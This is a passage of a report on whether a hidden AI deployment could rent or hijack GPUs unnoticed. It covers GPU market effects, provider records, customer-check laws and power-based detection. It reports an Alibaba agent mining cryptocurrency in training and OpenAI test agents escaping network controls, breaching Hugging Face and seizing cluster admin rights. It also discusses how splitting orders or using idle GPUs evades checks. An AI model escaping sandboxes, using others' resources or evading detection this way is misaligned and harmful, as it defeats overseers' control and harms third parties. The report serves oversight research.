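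Synergy's revenue figure allows a rough estimate of how many GPUs the neoclouds alone rent out. If they earned $9 billion in a quarter at an average of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, they were renting out between 1.4 and 2 million GPUs. The true number could be lower, because some revenue comes from storage and other services, but it has surely grown since. The next table assumes 1.5 million GPUs and fixed supply.

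| Footprint | Added demand | Price rise, demand elasticity 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| Medium | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Large | 6.7% | 27% | 13% | 6% |

On the central assumption, the large footprint would raise prices by about as much as the B200 rose in an average week that spring.

The effect would be greater if the tenant could rent only on short terms, because SemiAnalysis describes short-term rental as mostly leftover capacity. Suppose this segment is a tenth of the neocloud fleet, or 150,000 GPUs, and customers can't easily switch to longer contracts. A medium footprint would then add 0.7% to demand and raise short-term prices by 1.3%, still well within a normal week's movement. A large footprint would need two thirds of the segment, far too much for the formula, which holds only for small changes. Short-term prices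 would rise sharply, and the tenant probably still wouldn't get all its GPUs.

### The size at which the market would notice

A hidden tenant with a small footprint would use one node, which would affect prices far too little to show up in any index. It would displace nobody unless the market were sold out. In that case the tenant would have trouble finding a node, and if it found one, it would displace one customer, who would have no way of knowing.

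A medium footprint would not show in prices either, but it could show in availability. In 2025 a tenant could have rented 125 nodes from one provider with spare machines. In March 2026, when SemiAnalysis struggled to find even 64 GPUs, an order for 1,000 would have stood out to any salesperson who received it. The tenant could have split the order among 25 providers at five nodes each, but it would then have had to pass 25 sets of identity checks. It might also have had to sign a fixed term, since on-demand machines had sold out. SemiAnalysis' prices for terms of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, or about $2.1 million for this order.

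A hidden tenant could not rent GPUs on a large scale without being noticed. The largest contracts that SemiAnalysis describes cover the equivalent of about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, or more. GB300s are much more powerful than H100s, but a customer that wanted 100,000 GPUs of any recent kind would still be among the biggest in the industry. It would have to negotiate over buildings, power and networks, and a 25% advance on one quarter would be $210 million. Other customers would also notice, because capacity they had expected to rent would be gone.

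Noticing a large customer does not show whether it is unsanctioned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, nearly all of it rented, grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, so one well-known, legitimate customer added more than 100,000 a month on average. The world's stock roughly tripled in the same year, as chipmakers sold the equivalent of another 100,000 H100s about every three days. A short delay in deliveries could therefore tighten the market as much as a large hidden tenant would.

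Even when buyers announce their deals, analysts can only infer who moved the price. Epoch AI calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "most likely culprits" for a rise of about 30% in GPU-hour prices in early 2026. Analysts would have less evidence about the cause of an unexplained increase. S&P Global Energy's daily price assessments will make sudden moves easier to spot, but they contain no information about who is renting.

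Intruders would also not show up in market data if they used GPUs that a legitimate customer already rents and leaves idle. They would add to demand only if the customer would otherwise have given up those GPUs or had to rent more because of the intrusion. Finding a hidden tenant requires looking at individual contracts, and even a contract may not name the final user. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers often sign for a neocloud's capacity and then resell it to an AI developer.

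## Rules and records: what GPU providers know about their customers

Every GPU rental creates records, and a provider can learn a good deal from them without reading the customer's data. Whether anyone has to verify those records depends on the country. As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no general rule that cloud providers must identify their customers. Its new export rule requires checks on some rentals, but it targets Chinese companies and would affect a hidden AI tenant only by accident.

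### The records of an ordinary rental

When a customer opens an account, the provider takes a name, an email address and usually a phone number, and it logs the time and internet address of each login. It also records the card or bank account used for payment and the name on it, and a business that wants to pay by invoice may face a credit check. Many large clouds limit how many GPUs a new account can start, sometimes to zero. A customer who wants more has to request a higher quota, often stating a purpose, and software or an employee decides whether to approve it. The billing system records which machines ran, where and for how long. GPU servers fail fairly often, so the customer may also contact support staff.

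| Record | What it tells the provider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and logins | The name given, contact details, internet addresses | Who or what is giving the commands |
| Payment | Who pays, how much and how reliably | Whether the payer acts for someone else |
| Quota requests and contracts | GPUs wanted, length of rental, stated purpose | Whether the purpose is true |
| Usage logs | Type and number of GPUs, hours, volume of network traffic | Which model is running and what it writes |
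| Support contacts | Technical problems, the customer's manner of writing | Whether a person wrote the messages |

Some providers see more than this because of what they sell. A company that runs a model for the customer knows which model it is and handles every request. A company that rents out whole servers leaves the software to the customer. It may not know how busy the GPUs are, because the program that reads their activity counters runs on the customer's side, but it can still measure the server's power draw. Contracts and privacy law usually discourage the provider from looking inside the machine without a good reason.

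Providers' records are least useful for telling whether a human is in charge of an account. Cloud customers have for years used scripts to start servers in the morning, stop them at night and add more when traffic rises. An AI agent doing this would leave much the same log entries. A provider could find out by insisting on speaking to the account holder, but it has little reason to do so while the customer pays the bills.

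Resale also hides users. If a tenant sublets part of its cluster, the hardware owner has a record of the tenant, but only the tenant has a record of the person using the GPUs. The same gap arises when a marketplace rents out machines owned by many small operators.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The US government has considered making providers verify what customers tell them. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud infrastructure, because foreign hackers were using American servers. Three years later the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

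The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources such as servers and storage, and so included GPUs. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It set no minimum rental size, so the checks would have applied even to the rental of a single server. In practice, a provider would have had to question all of its customers, since it can't know which ones are foreign until it asks.

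A second part concerned AI directly. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to file a report if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. This part relied on an October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. That revocation did not cover the 2021 order, which called for the identity checks.

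The Department of Commerce (2024) took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. Akin Gump predicted in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* that a final rule would follow, but none seems to have appeared. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

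A more recent bill also suggests that providers have no such reporting duty. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said the bill would give companies the legal clarity to report. Some providers may therefore hesitate to report a tenant they suspect.

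### Export controls on remote access

Export law has gone further than the 2024 proposal, although its purpose is to keep advanced chips from China. An October 2023 rule barred exports of those chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule didn't specify whether this covered computing power delivered as a service. BIS had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could rent them in other countries.

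In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule would also have added a warning sign about renting out computing power to the know-your-customer guidance of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Similar customer checks survived as conditions of particular deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). They also appear in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires companies seeking licences to export certain chips to China to have checks against unauthorized remote access.

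Congress has tried to settle the matter by statute. The House text of the Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under the main export-control law (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's supporters in the Senate argued in a 2025 statement from Senator McCormick's office that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate had not voted for it by mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

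Without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

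The duty to check customers reaches data centres through their chip suppliers. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter has to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide them, the law presumes that the exporter knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for a restricted company, so a data centre may have to ask about its customers' customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" here, too, includes being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable.

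These checks could help an investigator looking for a hidden AI tenant, because they create ownership records that might not otherwise exist. But they concern where a customer's parent company is headquartered, which doesn't apply to a set of agents, and the main requirements don't include checking whether a person is running the account. The rule also seems to exclude GPUs that never leave the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries.

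How long the rule will last is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new legal authority. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which surprised many companies that had relied on its earlier advice. Separately, Nvidia says it will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. To meet that condition, buyers would have to know where their customers come from, whatever happens to the rule.

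### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has the most direct identity requirement of the three. Article 21 of its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires companies that offer cloud services or server hosting to obtain a user's real identity and to refuse service without it. The requirement applies to rentals of any size, including a single server. It is meant to prevent fraud and doesn't require companies to ask what the customer will compute.

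The EU and the UK appear to have no rule that makes cloud companies verify everyone who rents a GPU. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does so. The AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, supply or use AI systems, and NIS2 makes cloud companies protect their own networks and report serious incidents. Financial sanctions in both places bar providers from serving listed people or companies, which gives providers a reason to learn who their customers are, but they largely decide for themselves how to check.

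### The case for checking large customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed customer checks to address the risks of advanced AI in general. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, adjust it as technology changed, and require providers to keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones. The government would also need staff who understood the industry and agreements with other countries. Egan and Heim argue that such a scheme would be more precise and flexible than existing proposals. One practical reason is that a provider can close an account within minutes, while a government can't easily recall an exported chip.

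Heim, Egan and six co-authors developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The paper describes compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, able to secure systems, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules. Providers can do much of this with information they already hold for billing, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Without reading a customer's code, a provider could see that the customer had rented 10,000 linked GPUs for two months.

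A hidden AI tenant couldn't easily use money to get past an identity check, because it would have to present a real person or company whom the provider could later question. Stolen accounts weaken this protection, since the provider has already checked the rightful owner.

Thresholds are the scheme's main weakness against hidden deployments. Egan and Heim want one high enough to exempt developers who aren't working on frontier AI, which would also exempt anyone running a small deployment. The 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Running at 40% of their theoretical performance, 100,000 H100s would reach that total in about 29 days, 1,000 in about eight years and eight in about a thousand years. A training threshold wouldn't apply to a tenant that only runs a downloaded model, however many GPUs it rents.

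A threshold also works only if someone adds up each customer's orders across providers. No single provider can see that a customer has placed similar orders with 24 others. The government could collect and match the records, but it would then hold a register of who rents computing power and how much, which would be valuable to thieves and worrying to legitimate customers.

Privacy was a prominent industry objection to the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" for users who value the privacy and security of sensitive information. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but considered the proposed methods ineffective. According to Akin Gump's summary, other companies complained of cost and warned that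 honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the identity checks.

The warning about lost trade was strongest in 2024, when GPUs were plentiful and dissatisfied customers could go elsewhere. By March 2026 they had hardly any alternatives. The loss of privacy doesn't depend on the market, and it grows as the threshold falls. Covering eight-GPU rentals would mean examining many universities, start-ups and hobbyists to find one hidden tenant, if there was one at all.

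### Which footprints would trigger a check

The November rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a threshold that can be compared with the three footprints. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. On Nvidia's specifications, an H100 or H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 of those chips. The faster B200 has about 36,000 units, so the threshold is about 330 B200s.

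Eight H200s are therefore 1% of the threshold. A medium footprint of 1,000 exceeds it by about a third, and a large footprint of 100,000 is about 130 times the threshold. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Separate rentals from unconnected companies don't obviously meet that description. If 25 such companies each supplied 40 H200s, for a total of 1,000, each would be at about 5% of the threshold.

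| Check | Small (8 GPUs) | Medium (1,000 GPUs) | Large (100,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024, not in force | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, for foreign customers |
| US export rule of November 2026, restricted companies only | No | Yes, if at one site or linked sites | Yes |
| China's identity law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, revoked | No | No, short of eight years' training | Yes, after about a month's training |
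| Provider's own quota review | Often, for a new account | Almost certainly | Part of a negotiated contract |
| Negotiated contract | Sometimes | Usually | Always |

The last two rows reflect common commercial practice, which varies between providers. A hyperscaler may review a new account's first request for a GPU server, while a smaller provider may let an approved card start one immediately. These checks become stricter when GPUs are scarce, even without a new law. When neoclouds stopped renting out single nodes in early 2026, a customer who wanted eight GPUs was more likely to need to go through a salesperson.

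A quota review mainly protects the provider from unpaid bills and obvious abuse. A small tenant with a good payment record and a plausible purpose could pass it while being honest about everything except who was in charge. For 1,000 GPUs, a provider would normally ask about the customer's finances and plans, and might want to meet its engineers. For 100,000 GPUs, lawyers, lenders and chip suppliers would examine the customer before the provider committed the hardware. They would be checking whether the customer could pay and whether the deal was legal, but AI agents with no human behind them would still find it hard to get through months of such negotiations.

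## Incident records: unsanctioned workloads that were found

Identity checks can only stop a tenant that tries to rent, and the unsanctioned workloads described here ran on hardware or accounts that somebody else was already paying for. In two cases, at Alibaba and OpenAI, AI agents acted without instructions. People were responsible for the others, though some of them used AI agents to do the work.

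### Mining by an agent in training at Alibaba

ROME is an experimental agent that a team at Alibaba trained to write software and operate computers. On 31 December 2025, the team reported in *Let It Flow* that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training, although none of its tasks called for this.

In this kind of training, the agent attempts many tasks, each in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can run code without affecting other systems). Software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Alibaba's platform can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and its designers meant it to restrict each one's network access.

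Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the commands behind the traffic itself. It had also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba, which could have let someone there control the server.

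The account of the mining is two sentences long. The team doesn't give the number of GPUs, the hours or the cost, so nobody can place the case among the three footprints. Nor does it say whether the mining earned anything, who would have received the money, or how many of the alerts involved mining. The team analysed the incidents statistically but published only the categories it sorted them into. The logs are not public either, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that the agent was responsible.

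The team stresses that its first warning did not come from the training curves, which plot how well the model is learning, and it mentions no report on GPU use that raised suspicion. One possible reason is that GPUs are often idle in this kind of training. Most attempts at a task finish quickly, but a few run very long, leaving many GPUs with little to do until the last ones end. Mining during those spells would barely have slowed the training. However, the team writes that the mining diverted computing power from training and raised costs, which suggests that it displaced useful work. Without measurements, it is unclear whether the mining used idle time or displaced useful work.

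ROME's mining was an unsanctioned workload but not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the team had started the agent and knew it was running. The team didn't know about the mining program, but that program can't act on its own as an agent can.

### What OpenAI's agents used outside OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They went looking for material that would help them pass the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they also used computers and accounts belonging to customers of two other services:

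| Service | What the agents used | Dates given | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal, a cloud company | One customer's container | 12 July | Running code and relaying internet traffic |
| A storage service that OpenAI doesn't name | One user's account | 9–13 July | Storing files and credentials |
| Hugging Face | 41 servers that process datasets | 11–13 July | Running code and reaching internal data |

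A container is an isolated environment in which a cloud customer's program runs. The Modal customer had built an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Modal states that the agents never left this customer's container and that no other customer's workload was affected. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, who also says the weakness was in the customer's code. The agents therefore used a program that a paying customer had left open, rather than renting from Modal or finding unused machines there. Modal's statement doesn't include the amount of computing time they used or mention any alert of Modal's own.

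The agents' models ran only on OpenAI's hardware. The agents used these outside machines to run small programs, store files and pass messages. Nothing in OpenAI's chronology suggests that they took outside GPUs. OpenAI could still end the whole operation by stopping the tests, which it could not have done if the agents had been running elsewhere.

Agents also started programs inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in another test run gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster in its research environment. Early the next day, OpenAI's staff shut down six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and deleted 22 administrator accounts, all created by AI models. No other recorded incident comes as close to agents running their own workloads in a leading developer's cluster, but it is unclear what the pods computed or whether they had any GPUs.

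Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agents were conspicuous, and each failed attempt was another chance for somebody to notice them. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, counts thousands of short-lived sandbox sessions in the attack, and Fortune (2026) puts the recorded actions at about 17,600, most of which failed.

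OpenAI had several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 27 June a security tool flagged a program that was scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal server that supplied software packages. Staff investigating the outage found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents were on the internet again.

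On 19 July, an alert about unusual requests for access rights led OpenAI to the full story. On 20 July, twelve days after its agents had reached the internet, OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to them. The company owned the hardware, had started the agents and had already investigated them twice.

### LLMjacking and the bill

In most LLMjacking, intruders use a stolen access key to send queries to a commercial AI model. The queries run on the AI company's GPUs, not the victim's hardware, and the company bills the victim. To the company, the queries look like ordinary paid use of a valid account.

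Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described a series of these thefts in 2026. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. One attacker made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

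For comparison, $100,000 at Nebius's October rate would rent eight H200s for about three months, or about 770 H200s for a day. The thieves probably used fewer GPUs than that, because the price of a model call covers more than GPU time. Still, a stolen key can briefly give its user close to the computing power of a medium footprint, without the user having to find idle machines.

Google's researchers contrast these sudden charges with cryptojacking, which drains a victim's resources slowly. A miner earns a little for every hour on a machine, so he gains by staying there, while an LLMjacker can resell access to many customers at once and earn a lot before the victim cancels the key. One resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250. Google expects criminals to move from mining to LLMjacking because it pays faster.

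The press account of Google's findings doesn't explain how each company discovered the theft, but smaller cases are clearer. Tom's Hardware describes a Google Cloud customer who had set a $7 budget and woke up to a bill of about $18,000 after someone sent 60,000 requests with his key. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that thieves used a key belonging to a team of three developers in Mexico on 11 and 12 February 2026. The team normally spent about $180 a month.

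A bill can arrive too late to prevent a large loss. A customer in Japan told other users that his charges stood at $44,000 when he paused the service and then climbed to $128,000, according to Tom's Hardware, probably because charges take time to appear on the account. Mandiant therefore advises companies to also watch for changes to their AI services. In several of its cases, intruders switched on AI services that had been off, so an alert about that change would have arrived before the first charge.

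### Decoys that attract AI agents

Security companies also run decoy servers, called honeypots, that look unprotected and record whoever tries to use them. In summer 2026, a Symantec honeypot posed as an AI model that anyone could query. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that an automated attack tool connected to the honeypot and sent it the tool's complete instructions. The tool needed a language model to plan its actions, and its operators wanted to use a stranger's model instead of paying for one.

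The instructions were for the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. A day later, a request from another address directed the decoy to a script that would have installed a miner. Symantec recorded both without running either, so this operation took nothing from the decoy. It is unknown whether the operation succeeded elsewhere.

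The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Most of the requests were attempts to find AI models, use stolen keys, or find files that might contain passwords. They came from many different parties, and the total does not show how many found a working model.

Other companies have caught similar tools. Zenity Labs recorded three operators using its decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two of them used the servers to drive programs that automatically test systems for weaknesses. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine. Many of those machines are probably too small to run a leading model.

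Unlike an intruder on an idle GPU, an intruder who uses an exposed model needs no free memory and doesn't have to wait for a large model to load, because the owner has already loaded it. But the intruder can use only the model the owner has chosen, and the owner can shut it down at any time.

In these cases, AI agents looked for other people's computing power because people had told them to.

### Mining on supercomputers and AI clusters

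Criminals were mining cryptocurrency on research machines long before AI agents could. In May 2020, computing centres across Europe took supercomputers offline after a series of intrusions. The University of Edinburgh was the first to report one, according to ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. It shut down its supercomputer, ARCHER, after somebody exploited the login nodes, through which users connect. Researchers had been using ARCHER to study the coronavirus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020).

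SiliconANGLE counted at least a dozen targeted supercomputers in Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Spain. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, counts nearly a dozen and does not list Spain. ZDNet reported only a rumour of an attack there. The intruders logged in with credentials they had stolen from academic users.

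Headlines may overstate how many of these machines mined cryptocurrency. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centres, wrote that the intruders had installed mining software "in some instances". According to Vumetric's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* (2020), an alert from EGI's security team described some hosts that mined the cryptocurrency Monero and others that only relayed traffic. The mining may have made little use of GPUs, because Monero's designers chose a mining method that favours CPUs.

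It is also unclear what first alerted the centres, as none of them had published any details when TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* appeared. Hitting a dozen machines in one campaign probably made the intruders easier to detect, since centres that heard about Edinburgh had a reason to check their own machines. The intruders lost access to entire supercomputers within days of the first report, but it is not clear from these accounts how long they had been inside.

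The ShadowRay campaigns targeted AI clusters that run Ray, open-source software that spreads AI programs across many machines. Ray's developers intend it for private networks, but many users leave it open to the internet, where anyone can submit a job. Attackers exploited this in the first campaign, from September 2023 to March 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Oligo, which exposed that campaign, found that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers.

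Oligo discovered a second campaign in early November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) estimate that more than 200,000 Ray servers were open to the internet by then, though some were decoys and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. They found signs that the attackers may have been active since September 2024. If so, the campaign ran for about 14 months before anyone exposed it. They don't estimate how many machines or GPUs the campaign used.

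At least one of the affected clusters had A100s. On it, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilization, and they concluded that a miner was hidden from the dashboard. They may be right, but a legitimate program in the execution-idle state that Lei and colleagues describe could produce the same readings. The evidence of mining on CPUs is stronger, since several clusters showed 99% CPU use.

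Rival groups fought over the same machines, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers often ended legitimate programs to make room for their miners. Owners should have noticed that their programs kept stopping, and some may have cleaned their machines without telling anyone. The public discovery, however, came from Oligo, which was reviewing how its own customers used Ray. Oligo sells software to protect such systems and benefits from publicity about attacks on them, but the attackers' code was on a public site where others could have examined it.

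### Whether a frontier model has run on hijacked GPUs

No public case appears to involve the weights (parameters) of a frontier model, one of the most capable models from a leading developer, running on hijacked GPUs. The closest known case involves open-weight models. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers ran AI models inside cloud environments they had broken into, using the victims' computing power. Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group with suspected links to China. According to Techzine, the hackers used open-weight models so that no commercial AI provider could monitor their queries.

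This is close to the arrangement that worries METR, except that people are in charge instead of agents. It shows that somebody thought running a model on a victim's hardware was worth the effort. The size of the models matters because a small one may need only a single GPU.

Techzine also reports that Google has seen thieves take companies' AI models. This is a different crime, and Techzine doesn't connect it with the use of hijacked GPUs.

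OpenAI's chronology of the Hugging Face incident records no copying of weights. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July, moved its saved copies to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them.

Criminals can use a frontier model more easily by stealing an access key than by stealing the model's weights. A stolen key works immediately, on GPUs that the developer maintains, until someone cancels it. Stealing the weights requires a much harder break-in, and the thief must then find suitable hardware to run them. This would appeal mainly to someone who needed a model that nobody else could switch off, which a rogue deployment would also need.

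### How the cases came to light

The table sets out what is publicly known about how each case was found:

| Case | Size on record | Time before discovery | First known sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Not published | Not published | Firewall alerts about network traffic |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 41 servers | Days | Hugging Face's own intrusion detection |
| OpenAI's agents at Modal | One container | Unclear | Apparently the investigation at Hugging Face |
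| Three thefts of Google Cloud keys | $18,000 to $128,000 | One or two days where known | The bill |
| Google and Mandiant's LLMjacking cases | Up to $1 million | Hours or longer | Not explained |
| ShadowRay, second campaign | Not published | Possibly 14 months | Research by an outside company |
| European supercomputers | About a dozen targeted | Unclear | Unclear |

Bills led to discovery in three cases, all LLMjacking. Network alerts led to discovery in one case, ROME's mining, and gave OpenAI an early warning that it did not follow up. Performance complaints led to no discoveries, although the 4 July outage at OpenAI came close. It exposed an intrusion into a package server rather than a program running on somebody's GPUs. No one is known to have found any of these workloads by looking at a GPU utilization report.

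These counts are too small to estimate rates from, and they include only workloads that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 unsanctioned workloads are running, half of which produce a large bill and half of which use idle GPUs that the owner has already paid for. If owners discover 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the record will contain 45 cases of the first kind and five of the second. A reader would conclude that nine in ten unsanctioned workloads produce a large bill, when only half do.

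The recorded bills are also far larger than a small workload would produce. Some victims in Google's cases incurred more than $100,000 in a day, while renting eight H200s on a victim's account would add about $1,000 a day at Nebius's October rate. For the developers in Mexico, that addition would have doubled the usual monthly bill in about four hours, but for a company that already spends $100,000 a day on computing, it would be a 1% increase.

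Discovery doesn't guarantee publication either. Alibaba's team described ROME's mining in a few paragraphs of a long technical paper about training methods, and the public might never have heard of it if the team had left them out. Mandiant's clients remain anonymous, and victims who remove a miner rarely write about it. Decoys avoid part of this problem because they record intruders whether or not any victim notices. But they attract only intruders who search the open internet, and an agent already inside a developer's cluster would have no reason to touch one.

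Miners in the ShadowRay campaign used exposed AI clusters for 14 months before anyone reported it, so other mining campaigns that began in the past year are probably still running unreported. There is no similar reporting delay to reason from for AI agents that run copies of their own model on other people's GPUs, because no such case is on record. It may not have happened, or nobody may have found it.

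## Experiments: detecting hidden workloads from power and telemetry

A program that doesn't appear in the scheduler's records still draws power. Several research groups have tested whether power draw and chip readings can reveal such hidden workloads. Most of them wanted to help inspectors enforce an agreement limiting AI training, so they looked for training that the hardware's owner was concealing. Their detection rates are high, but in a rogue deployment the owner isn't the one hiding the workload, and the workload often isn't training.

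### How much power a hidden workload adds

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, roughly what it draws under sustained full load. If an idle one draws 20% of that, or 140 watts, running it at full load adds 560 watts. The table applies this figure to the three footprints, at a large site drawing 100 megawatts and in a machine room drawing 2 megawatts.

| Footprint | Added power | Share of a 100-megawatt site | Share of a 2-megawatt room |
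|---|---|---|---|
| Small (8 GPUs) | 4.5 kilowatts | 0.0045% | 0.22% |
| Medium (1,000 GPUs) | 560 kilowatts | 0.56% | 28% |
| Large (100,000 GPUs) | 56 megawatts | 56% | Would not fit |

The 20% is probably a little high for a GPU with nothing loaded. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.5 watts on idle H100s and about 695 watts during a demanding benchmark, which would raise the medium footprint's addition to about 620 kilowatts. The addition would be smaller if the GPUs already had a program loaded, because they would then draw well above bare idle. It would also be smaller for inference (running a finished model), which usually takes less power than training. If inference averaged half the rated power, 1,000 GPUs would add only 210 kilowatts.

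Whether anyone could detect such an addition depends on how much the site's load already varies. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth the power draw of training clusters, contrasts them with ordinary cloud data centres, which run so many small jobs that their total load changes slowly, over minutes or hours. A large training cluster may shed 80% to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. An extra 560 kilowatts would be invisible in any single reading amid swings of that size. An average over several hours could reveal it, but only to an operator who knew how much energy the approved jobs should have used.

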